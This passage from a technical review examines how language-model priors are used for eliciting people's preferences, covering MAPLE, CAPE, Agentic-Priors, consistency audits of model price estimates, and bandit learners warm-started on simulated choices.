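*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) also uses the language model to infer the direction of a preference from what the person has said. Someone planning a drive might write that they are taking the family through the countryside and aren't in a hurry. The model converts this into weights on ten concepts, including time, safety and scenery. The system samples several sets of weights and uses their spread as the prior. The person then compares pairs of routes, and the system updates the weights with the same Bradley–Terry formula as OPEN.

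This is partly a language-model prior and partly reading comprehension. The driver asked for scenery outright, but a model that gives extra weight to safety because children are in the car is using background knowledge. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) relies even more on reading. Instead of asking the person most of the questions, it has a language model choose among flights, products or exam schedules based on the person's stated goals.

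With simulated users and five comparisons each, MAPLE predicted 85 to 88 percent of route choices, depending on the language model, against 79 percent for a method that used the comparisons alone. On household tasks, it predicted 83 to 92 percent, against 82 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE predicted 83 percent of the household choices, but the extra penalty for the robot's behaviour under the user's true preferences was 3.90, compared with 1.40 when no language was used. The researchers traced this to a few instructions for which the model had inferred badly wrong starting weights.

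MAPLE also accounts for how hard a question is to answer, which expected information gain ignores. Informative questions are often hard because a system is least sure of the answer when two routes look about equally good, and the person may well be unsure for the same reason. In the routing test, simulated users could answer about 64 percent of all possible comparisons but only 43 percent of those the system chose because it was unsure of the answer. When a language model went down the list of informative comparisons and took the first one it judged answerable, the figure rose to 58 percent.

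### An interview before the flat-hunting

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) reports the comparison that OPEN's study lacked. The system is for people looking for a home, who see few listings before they commit to one. A language model playing an estate agent asks the person up to five questions, then returns firm limits, such as a maximum price, and a ranking of the features by importance. The system draws a set of weights from the ranking and uses them to answer five made-up comparisons between listings before asking the person to compare homes.

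The researchers compared three starting points on listings from Madrid. The figures are the percentage of pairs of homes that the system ranked correctly at the end.

| Starting point | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Weights drawn from the model's ranking | 61.3 | 57.3 |
| Fixed weights that the researchers chose | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Exact weights from the model | 48.8 | 55.8 |

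The paper's claim of 25 percent better accuracy compares the first row with the third. The ranking scored less than a point higher than fixed weights, with a margin of error of 2.4 points on each figure. That gain may also reflect the limits on price and size, which the runs with fixed weights did not have. With Gemini, exact weights from the model did no better than putting the homes in random order. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in a wrong starting point. They also suspect that the fixed weights did well because they favour low prices, which suited almost all the simulated home-seekers.

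The formula for drawing weights, which the researchers adapted from OPEN, again centres every weight on zero. OPEN keeps many possible weights, so positive and negative ones balance, but this system draws only a single set. For a student whose top priority is a low price, the made-up comparisons are as likely to favour expensive homes as cheap ones, and if they favour expensive homes, the system has to correct that using the real answers. This may be one reason the ranking added so little.

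The experiments did not test the interview itself. Instead, the language model produced the ranking from a short description of each simulated person, such as a student on a tight budget. There were four such descriptions. The results are therefore evidence about how to use a ranking once a system has one, but not about whether five questions from an artificial estate agent would produce a good one.

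### Links learned from other users

A system can learn some links between preferences from records of other people instead of a language model's general knowledge. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with CAPE, a system that finds out how someone wants an answer explained. CAPE learns which preferences tend to occur together from the complete profiles of earlier users. It then asks a new user about formal definitions if she has rejected a conversational tone, or about humour if she has welcomed one. After five questions, it predicts her whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

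CAPE's links between preferences have the same form as the link between diapers and baby formula. CAPE assumes that a hidden user type explains why some preferences go together, and that preferences are otherwise independent. It can learn that people who like detail also like worked examples, but it cannot represent someone who finds worked examples useful only alongside detail.

Bose and colleagues scored the resulting answers on a scale where a generic answer gets 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences gets 100.

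| Subject | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

The paper emphasises CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning, in which an 8-billion-parameter language model learned to ask questions by trial and error. CAPE uses about 12,000 parameters. But a system that asks nothing and treats everyone as average scores 75.5, so asking five questions added about five points.

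Choosing the questions carefully made little difference. On the judge's five-point scale, random questions scored within 0.01 points of the best selection rule in every subject. In a separate comparison, careful selection did as well with five questions as random selection did with six. The learned links mattered more, since without them accuracy stayed close to that of the average profile no matter how many questions the system asked.

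CAPE's method does not consult a language model about what people want, but its test data came from one. The profiles are from *PrefDisco*, for which Li and colleagues generated artificial people and used a language model to decide which preferences were relevant to each. Some of the links that CAPE learned may therefore be the language model's own assumptions. To have enough data for each preference, the experiment also left out any held by fewer than three users, which removed the most unusual ones. *VISTA* (2026) applies a similar method to survey questions. It uses data from earlier respondents to estimate how each answer bears on the answers to be predicted, and it asks some people fewer questions than others.

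### The question a confident prior leaves out

OPEN's prior takes no side, so it never makes a system sure of something it hasn't asked about. A language model asked about single shoes would take a side, and rightly so for nearly everyone. Its confidence changes what the question is worth. If the prior gives 99 percent to B, the chance of a yes is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.

An answer that predictable has an entropy of only 0.32 bits, and mistakes still account for 0.29 of them. About 0.04 bits remain.

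| Prior probability of B (pairs only) | Information from asking about one shoe | Probability of A after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 bits | 95% |
| 90% | 0.30 bits | 68% |
| 99% | 0.04 bits | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 bits | 2% |

Suppose the shop could also ask about ten ordinary matters, such as colour, on which the prior is even. The first question on each provides 0.71 bits of information. A second, independent question about colour, if the customer can answer it, provides 0.17 bits, and a third only 0.01 if the first two answers agreed. A rule that always picks the most informative question would therefore ask at least twenty others before the one about a single shoe. With CAPE's limit of five questions, it would never ask about the shoe. A system that stops when the expected information is low, as *VISTA* does, might also stop before asking about it.

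This is sensible for 99 customers in 100, but the hundredth, who wants one shoe, is never asked about it. If she were asked once and said yes, the value of a follow-up question would rise to 0.43 bits, and the rule would then ask it. The calculation also depends on the prior's estimate of how rare she is. If 10 percent of customers want single shoes and the language model's estimate is 1 percent, the rule undervalues the question by a factor of eight.

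Rating questions by how much they improve decisions, instead of by how much information they provide, doesn't solve the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes that approach to household tasks, starting from candidate profiles with a probability for each. Suppose a program must decide whether to buy a lone left shoe for $30. After one yes, it gives A a 16 percent chance and values the shoe at about $6, so it wouldn't buy. After a second yes, it values the shoe at $31 and would buy. Since no single answer can change the decision, a rule based only on the next answer rates the question at zero.

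*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) reported the same problem in a car-rental test with 26 attributes. Generalised additive independence (GAI) models add up values for small groups of attributes, so they can represent some dependence between attributes, which OPEN cannot do. After 20 to 30 questions on average, the computed value of every remaining question fell to zero, and the system then chose questions at random. Random questions would eventually reach the single shoe, but most shoppers would have stopped answering by then.

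### What it costs to ask anyway

The simplest remedy is to ask every customer the single-shoe question. Of 100 customers, 99 would gain nothing from it, and about five of those would say yes by mistake. With one follow-up for every yes, the shop asks about 106 questions to find one atypical person. That is roughly one extra question per customer, which is manageable for one convention but not for a system that has twenty to check and can ask only five questions.

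Another option is to trust the language model less. If the system gives the model's prior 90 percent of the weight and an uninformed prior the other 10, the probability of A rises from 1 to 5.9 percent, and the question's expected information becomes 0.19 bits. In the example with ten ordinary matters, the question would come eleventh instead of twenty-first. The drawback is that if a typical customer said yes by mistake, the probability of A would jump to 54 percent, and the system would need at least one more question to correct the error.

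Some statistical methods for handling a wrong prior would make matters worse here. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) rates each question by its value under the least favourable small change to the prior. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) models an opponent who adjusts the assumptions to make the answers uninformative. For the shoe question, the least favourable change is towards still greater confidence in B. If the prior probability of B could lie anywhere between 98 and 99.9 percent, the question's rating would fall from 0.04 bits to 0.004. These methods guard against overrating a question, but the atypical customer needs a question that the prior already underrates.

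A measure in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) suits her better. It scores an experiment by how well it could reveal that the model is wrong. The researchers tried it on a spring and on a model of an F-16 aircraft, not on people's preferences. A shop that reserved one question in five for such checks would have a fifth fewer questions for other purposes, and would still have to decide which assumptions to check first.

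People can also state a preference without being asked if an example prompts them. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), a student looking for a room mentions only price, sees some examples, and then objects that one is furnished. The student reads examples instead of answering questions, but this reveals a preference only if one of the examples conflicts with it. A shop that shows only pairs of shoes would not prompt a customer to say they want a pair, so at least one of its examples has to be a single shoe.

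## Priors tested against seven surveys of real choices

A rule for choosing questions depends on the prior it starts from, but most of the studies described so far tested their priors on simulated people. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven datasets of choices by real people. Its system has a language model estimate a person's trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converts the estimates into a prior for Bayesian updating. The researchers also worked out how many people one would have to survey to get an equally good prior without a language model.

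### From francs per hour to a probability

The system uses the multinomial logit, which multiplies each attribute of an option by the person's weight for that attribute and adds up the results. If V₁ to V_J are the totals for J options, the probability that the person picks option j is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)].

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that OPEN and MAPLE use, and again only the differences between totals matter.

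A language model has little basis for guessing the weights directly, because they have no natural units. A weight of −0.7 on travel time could describe a hurried or a patient traveller, depending on whether time is measured in minutes or hours. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the model for amounts of money and convert them to weights themselves.

One of their datasets concerns the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. Suppose the language model estimates that a commuter would pay 30 francs to save an hour. The system gives cost a weight of −1 per franc, so the weight on time is

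−30 / 60 = −0.5 per minute.

It then divides all the totals by the standard deviation of the fares in the survey, which measures how widely they vary. If the standard deviation is 20 francs, a fare difference of 20 francs changes the total by 1. The researchers, not the language model, therefore set how strongly a given saving affects the traveller's choice, and they make the same assumption for every dataset with prices.

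Say an ordinary train takes 160 minutes and costs 50 francs, while the Swissmetro takes 80 minutes and costs 70. The 80 minutes saved are worth 40 francs to the commuter and cost her 20, so the Swissmetro is ahead by 20 francs, or 1 on the new scale. If she has no car, the formula gives

P(Swissmetro) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73.

The language model also estimates how much more she would pay for one kind of transport than for another if time and fare were equal. If she would pay 10 francs extra to stay on an ordinary train, the lead shrinks to half and the probability to 0.62.

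These weights are only the centre of the prior. The system puts a wide bell curve around each one, with a standard deviation of 1 for every person and dataset. If travel times in the survey have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the commuter's weight on time becomes −1 on the system's scale, and the prior gives a 16 percent chance that she prefers longer journeys. The prediction averages over all these possibilities, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.64 when only the uncertainty about time and money is counted.

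Once she starts choosing, the system applies Bayes' rule:

p(β | D) ∝ P(y₁ | β) × P(y₂ | β) × … × p(β).

Here β is the whole set of weights, D is the record of her choices, y₁ is her first choice, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose she takes the ordinary train. If her time is worth 30 francs an hour, that choice had a probability of 0.27. If it is worth 9 francs an hour, the 80 minutes are worth 12 francs, and the probability was 0.60. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds of 9 francs against 30 by about 2.2.

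### Seven datasets and two scores

Six of the datasets come from surveys in which people chose among imaginary options: Swiss journeys, new cars in the United States, new cars in China, electric or petrol cars, six-packs of beer, and credit cards. The seventh, a set of travel diaries from London, records trips people actually made.

Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people from each dataset. They hid three of each person's choices, revealed the others one at a time, and predicted the hidden ones at every step. They repeated this in five random orders. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a small open model, and it gave all its estimates for a person in one reply. In one version it received only the task, with a description such as "a US car buyer". In the other it also received personal details, such as age, income or the purpose of a trip.

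The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of hidden choices in which the person took the option with the highest predicted probability. It ignores confidence, so a prediction of 51 percent counts the same as one of 99 percent. Log-loss is the average of −ln p over all hidden choices, where p is the predicted probability of the option the person took. Lower is better. A prediction of 90 percent scores 0.11 if it is right, and 2.30 if the person takes the option that had the other 10 percent. Giving three options equal chances always scores 1.10.

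For comparison, the researchers built priors from the remaining respondents' answers with a hierarchical Bayes model, which estimates the average weights in a population and how much they vary from person to person. They fitted it to surveys of increasing size until it outperformed the language-model prior. The number of respondents at that point is the survey size that the language-model prior is equivalent to. The survey-based column in this table uses all the remaining respondents, between 284 and 1,204 per dataset.

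| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and person | Survey-based prior | Worth in surveyed people, by log-loss | Worth in surveyed people, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 | Under 6 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 | Under 2 |
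| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 | Under 3 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 | 4 |

With personal details, the language-model prior was more accurate than the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swissmetro and London data, are partly an artefact, because the uninformed prior did worse there than picking at random, which would have been right 35 and 25 percent of the time, respectively. Its weights centre on zero, so the cheapest option is best for about half the possible people and the most expensive for the other half, and an option in the middle rarely gets the highest probability. Measured against random picks, the gains are still large, at 27.5 points for Swissmetro and 37 for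 London.

The benefits are smaller when measured by log-loss. For the choice between electric and petrol cars, it fell only from 0.697 to 0.689. For Chinese car buyers, it rose from 1.100 to 1.150, although that difference could be due to chance.

The last two columns show a smaller benefit. By log-loss, the prior was worth between about 6 and 40 surveyed people. By accuracy, it was worth at most about 6, except for beer, where the estimate of 65 is very uncertain (95 percent interval 19 to 432). Even these figures can overstate the benefit. The prior for Chinese car buyers is worth 6 people by log-loss even though it is no better than an uninformed one, because hierarchical models fitted to fewer than 6 people are badly overconfident. A business that can question forty customers before launching a service therefore has little reason to ask a language model instead.

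To find out why the prior was less accurate, the researchers swapped parts of it with the survey-based prior. Using the survey's estimate of the spread changed cold-start accuracy by at most 2 points, so the shortfall was in the trade-offs that Qwen had estimated. The spread mattered later, because it includes which weights tend to rise and fall together across people, so each choice reveals more. After 11 choices of credit card, accuracy was 70.9 percent with the fixed spread and 77.5 percent with the survey's.

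On three of the datasets, the choice among seven other open models made little difference, except that Gemma-3-12B produced implausibly large monetary values and lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy on the Swissmetro and US car data. None of these models had more than about 32 billion parameters, so the results may understate what the largest commercial models can do.

### Asking for weights, and asking for predictions

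An earlier method, *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), prompts a language model directly for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in a simple predictive model. It repeats the request in 100 wordings and mixes the answers into one prior. The method was intended for medical use. One test involved predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, where each label required a urine test. The predictive model reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study with this prior than with an uninformed one.

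Arcanjo and colleagues adapted AutoElicit to the choice data. Without personal details, it beat their own method on the Swissmetro data, with 69.3 percent against 62.5, but lost on London trips, electric cars and beer. The other three comparisons were inconclusive. Some of the losses may have occurred because AutoElicit doesn't elicit constants, which here include how much a Londoner prefers driving to walking and how readily a shopper buys no beer. However, the same omission applied to the Swissmetro data, where AutoElicit did better.

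AutoElicit's log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets. For credit cards, it predicted 66.1 percent of choices correctly, but its log-loss was 0.758, worse than the 0.693 from giving each card an even chance, because it assigned far too much probability to its wrong predictions.

The researchers also tried skipping the prior and asking Qwen for the probability of each option, given the personal details and any past choices. With no past choices, this was significantly less accurate than using the prior on two datasets, by 18 points on London trips and 7 on credit cards, and not significantly better on any. As choices accumulated, it fell further behind on four datasets. Capstick and colleagues offer a reason. They found that language models were inconsistent in updating their predictions as Bayes' rule would after seeing data. LaMPP's image-labelling experiment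 gave a similar result when GPT-3 had to weigh the evidence itself.

### Knowing the task and knowing the person

Most of the prior's value came from Qwen's knowledge of the task. On four datasets, the prior was more accurate without any information about the person, although only the difference for credit cards was statistically significant (65.9 percent without it and 62.7 percent with it). Judged by log-loss, the prior was worth data from about the same number of surveyed people with or without personal details on all but two datasets. Removing those details reduced its value from 10 people to 6 on Swissmetro and from 38 to 22 on beer.

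Personal details raised accuracy by 15 points for London trips, 8 for beer and 7 for the Swissmetro. The London details include whether someone has a driving licence, a car or a free travel pass, and the beer details include how often the person buys beer and what they usually pay. These are close to records of behaviour. The credit card data contain only age, gender and income, from which Qwen seems to have drawn wrong conclusions. But the survey-based prior also gained little from personal details except on London trips and beer, so part of the problem is that most of these details are weak predictors of what people choose.

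A person's own choices quickly became more informative than the prior. Someone who drove on one trip, for example, will probably drive on the next, whatever anyone assumed beforehand. On London trips, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy between the language-model prior and the uninformed one, though the language-model prior kept an advantage in log-loss. After five choices of beer, accuracy had risen from 48 to 74 percent. On the Swissmetro, US car and credit card data, the language-model prior kept a lead of 2 to 4 points in accuracy until the last step that every participant reached.

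### Ranges sixteen times too narrow

The researchers used the Swissmetro data to compare three ways of setting the prior's standard deviation. One was to fix it at 1. Another was to ask Qwen for a plausible range for each amount, so that the prior could be narrower where the model's uncertainty was lower. The third was to ask Qwen for the estimates eight times and use the spread of its answers.

| Spread of the prior | Accuracy at cold start | Log-loss at cold start | Accuracy after six choices | Log-loss after six choices |
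|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's ranges as given | 66.5% | 0.883 | 70.1% | 0.842 |
| Qwen's ranges × 4 | 65.7% | 0.908 | 72.9% | 0.703 |
| Qwen's ranges × 16 | 54.7% | 0.975 | 72.8% | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 70.1% | 0.821 | 72.1% | 0.765 |
| Fixed standard deviation of 1 | 62.5% | 0.853 | 72.4% | 0.624 |

Qwen's own ranges made the prior so narrow that six choices hardly changed the log-loss. The researchers had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread. Suppose Qwen's range for what a traveller would pay to save an hour is 20 to 40 francs. A range sixteen times as wide, around the same midpoint, runs from −130 to 190 francs. It includes people who would pay a great deal to arrive later, so it gives little information about the value of time. Accuracy at a cold start fell as a result.

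Qwen's ranges may describe its uncertainty about the average traveller of a given type. A prior for one person also has to cover the differences between travellers, which are much larger. The spread of repeated answers also leaves out these differences, since it reflects randomness in how the model generates text. The factor of sixteen comes from one dataset and one small model, and it measures which width makes learning fast, so other models or surveys could need a different correction. Narrow ranges do no harm before the first choice, when the eight answers gave the best accuracy of any option in the table. They became a disadvantage only once there was evidence to learn from.

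### What a sum of attributes leaves out

In all seven datasets, people choose one journey or product at a time, and the model adds up its attributes. In the shoe formula, a·l + b·r + g·l·r, the system estimates a and b but has no g, so it cannot represent a pair that is worthless when split. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a language model can guess which items are complements.

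In the car surveys, the value of one attribute can depend on another. The prompts ask for one amount for fast charging on a plug-in hybrid and another for fast charging on a fully electric car. But the researchers specified that dependence in advance, and Qwen only filled in the amounts.

Only the beer prompt includes a question about a purchase threshold, the highest price at which the shopper would still buy a basic six-pack instead of nothing. This price measures her willingness to pay for one six-pack, but it doesn't show whether she has a threshold preference. Detecting a threshold preference would require questions about different quantities, such as whether two six-packs are any use to someone expecting thirty guests.

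The method does not rule out such questions. A researcher could ask how much more a left shoe is worth to someone who already has the right one, and convert the answer into g just as the system converts the value of an hour. The resulting prior might stay useful for longer than the priors did here. Most of these surveys vary prices and other attributes from one question to the next, so every answer provides some information about the weights. But purchases of complete pairs cannot reveal g, so a good guess about g would still be useful no matter how many of those purchases were observed.

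### Two routes to the same dollar amount

One way to obtain g from a language model is to ask what the pair and each shoe are worth, then subtract the shoes' separate values from the pair's. The other is to ask directly how much having both adds. The two results match only if the model's answers are consistent with each other.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models for this kind of consistency, using single items instead of bundles. Several of them had also worked on LISTEN, which relies on a language model's judgements. The team gave each model a short description of someone's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and asked for the most that person would pay for an item. They also presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between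 them.

As an invented example, suppose a model says the person would pay up to $300 for a slow flight and $380 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $220 and the fast one $360. The slow flight leaves the person $80 better off and the fast one only $20, so the fast flight would have to become $60 cheaper to be equally attractive. One of the local tests compares this result with the model's direct answer to the second question. In general, for offers A and B,

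direct answer for A and B = [value of B − price of B] − [value of A − price of A].

If the direct answer is −$10, the two methods differ by $50 but both favour the slow flight. If it is +$15, they favour different flights.

The other local test uses only the second kind of question. The direct answer for A and C should equal the answer for A and B plus the answer for B and C, just as the height between two floors is the height up to the landing plus the height from there to the next floor.

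Both tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever item they end up with. The tests assume nothing about how an item's attributes combine, so a model could pass while describing someone with very unusual tastes. Ford and colleagues applied the tests to 48 pairs of flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and averaged 15 separate answers to each question. They also looked for the single list of item values that best fit all of a model's answers about one person and one kind of product. The typical error is how far the answers departed from that list, as a percentage of the average price.

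| Model | Typical error: flights | Typical error: apartments | Typical error: hotels | Direct answer differs from item values | Direct answer differs from sum of steps | The two methods favour different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 53.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 38.5% | 2.1% |
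| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 55.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

The fourth and fifth columns of figures give the share of comparisons where the disagreement was too large to be random variation between replies. The last column gives the number of clear reversals in the test that uses item values. In the overall test, no model's answers fitted a single set of values in all nine groups of questions, and five of the six models failed in every group.

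The size of the errors matters more than whether a model failed an exact test. For flights and apartments, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price, and the two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 1 to 6 of the 48 pairs. The hotel errors were large, but the hotel test was also the most unusual. It combined three ratings with three prices, so it included a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The fitted list also had only three values to account for 23 questions, compared with about 20 values for 38 or 39 questions for flights and apartments. Qwen's low failure rates don't show that it was the most consistent model, because its hotel errors were the largest and a disagreement is harder to establish when answers vary a lot from one reply to the next.

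Errors also tended to grow when the researchers split a comparison into smaller steps. With GPT-OSS 120B, the sum of two steps differed from the direct answer by an average of 8.3 percent of the price, and the sum of sixteen steps by 36.2 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.8 and 11.6 percent. These averages cover only four comparisons.

Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the audit cannot show that a language model is less reliable than the person it stands in for. It does indicate how large a complementarity has to be before it could show up in a model's dollar estimates. In the auction example, Cecilia might pay a premium of $24 to $36 for a stylus that works with her $600 tablet. A 5 percent error on the $720 bundle is $36, which could hide the premium or make it look like a discount. For a pair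 of shoes worth $80 together and nothing apart, the same percentage error would not matter.

### Choosing between two lives

Inconsistent answers can still be useful if they predict what people want. The best evidence that they do comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). Americans read pairs of stories, each describing a whole life from career and family to cause of death, and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as household income and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning.

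| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate choice | GPT-5.4 after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Approximate share of choices that agree | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with own choice on repeating the question | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of people's answers were in effect random, compared with less than 10 percent of GPT-5.4's. The same estimates imply that a second person who never answered at random would reach a correlation of about 0.31, so most of GPT-5.4's advantage comes from making fewer random choices.

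The rest comes from following the majority. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the life that most people preferred in 86 percent of pairs when it chose immediately and 92 percent after reasoning, with a margin of error that includes 100 percent. Perfect knowledge of the majority's preferences would have produced a correlation of only about 0.38, because people differ and their answers are noisy. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted what Americans in general prefer nearly as well as this test could measure.

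The immediate version of GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to people in the weight its choices gave each attribute. Relative to income, it gave a longer life about 45 percent more weight than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31 percent less, though neither difference was statistically significant. Reasoning improved the predictions but moved these weights further from people's. With reasoning, the weight on a longer life was more than twice the human figure. The order of the two stories affected the immediate version's choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

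Memorized results cannot explain these findings, because the researchers ran GPT-5.4 before releasing their results. *Agentic-Priors* uses only public datasets, and Qwen's training text may have included estimates based on them. Arcanjo and colleagues report no test for this. Capstick and colleagues did test for it, and their study used private records of people with dementia.

The life stories provide more evidence about weights than about preference structure. Extra years are probably worth more to someone in good health, which would make health and a long life complements. The stories vary in both, but the main analysis adds the two effects together and does not estimate how one changes the value of the other.

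The study also agrees with *Agentic-Priors* about individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated their main analyses after telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as money, work and risk. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. On average, about one person in five truly preferred the life that the majority rejected, and the researchers do not claim that a language model can identify those people.

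## When a wrong starting guess does worse than none

The priors in the choice surveys were used only to predict what people would pick. A shop or a news site also has to choose what to show people while it is still learning, and each item it shows takes the place of another. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A learner (here, a program) repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. In a contextual bandit, the learner also knows something about the person it is choosing for, such as their age.

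Regret measures the total value a learner loses compared with making the best choice every time. If a customer would have bought socks but the shop offered her a hat she didn't want, regret rises by one sale. At a cold start the learner picks more or less at random, so most of its regret comes early. A good prior reduces this early regret, but a bad one can make it larger than it would be with no prior.

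### A head start from simulated people

In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) trained a learner on simulated people before using it with real ones. They drew each simulated person's characteristics at random, described them in words, and had a language model choose between two options in the role of that person. They trained the learner on these choices as if they were real, and it continued to learn from real responses once in use. The researchers asked for choices between pairs because the model gave nearly the same score to every option when it scored them one at a time.

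The language model plays no part once real users arrive. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gives a reason to keep it out of that stage. When a language model was itself the learner, renaming three options could take its performance from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst, even though their payoffs stayed the same.

The learner in the 2024 study, LinUCB, scores each option by adding up its weighted attributes, with a bonus for options it has little data on. The weights can depend on the person, so it can learn that older people care more about a vaccine's side effects. It cannot learn that the value of one attribute depends on another, so these experiments concern attribute weights, not preference structure.

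In the first experiment, the learner chose among four styles of charity email, and GPT-4o simulated the donors. Training on GPT-4o's own simulated choices reduced regret by 26 percent. Training on three other models' choices reduced it by 14 to 17 percent, the figure the researchers emphasise. The second experiment used real answers from a July 2020 survey in which 1,970 Americans each chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Training on 10,000 simulated people reduced regret over the first 1,000 real choices by 19 to 20 percent, depending on the model. For GPT-3.5, the reduction was 19 percent over those first 1,000 choices but 8 percent over all 9,855.

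Alamdari and colleagues warned that simulated preferences could in theory leave a learner worse off than a cold start if they differed enough from real ones, but had not seen this happen.

### Spoiling the simulated answers on purpose

Cao and Wilson then joined a larger team that looked for cases where a wrong starting guess does worse than none. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the vaccine test and added two more American surveys. In one, 1,714 people chose which of two imaginary immigrants to admit to the country. In the other, about 2,100 people chose holiday destinations from sets of three, which the researchers cut to two by randomly dropping one of the rejected destinations. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, all well behind the leading models of 2026, generated the simulated choices.

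Before training, the researchers corrupted between zero and 70 percent of the simulated choices, either by replacing them with random picks (random replacement) or by reversing them (preference flipping). The results below show how flipping GPT-4o's vaccine choices affected the percentage of regret saved compared with a cold start.

| Simulated choices flipped | 1,000 simulated choices | 3,000 | 10,000 |
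|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −19.5 | −32.4 |

The head start still helps when 30 percent of the simulated data is flipped, but it nearly vanishes at 40 percent and becomes a loss from 50 percent upward. More simulated data helps when the data is good, but when 70 percent is flipped, using ten times as much makes the loss four times as large.

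Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Flipping a share p of the choices multiplies the learner's weights by about 1 − 2p, the same factor as in Soumalias and colleagues' proof about course allocation. With 30 percent of choices flipped, the weights shrink to about 0.4 of their size but still point the right way, so the learner tends to favour the right vaccine. With 70 percent flipped, the factor is about −0.4, so the weights point the wrong way.

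The loss at 50 percent is more surprising, because the simulated choices are then random and contain no information. A learner trained on them starts with weights near zero, as a cold one does, but with more confidence in those weights. It treats the 10,000 random choices as strong evidence that people don't care about side effects or how well a vaccine works, and it is slow to move away from that conclusion.

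The flips in the table come on top of the language model's own errors, so the table does not show that a model can safely be wrong 30 percent of the time. If a model agrees with real people on 70 percent of choices, flipping 40 percent of its answers lowers agreement to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent. The head start therefore disappears when the simulated answers are barely better than chance.

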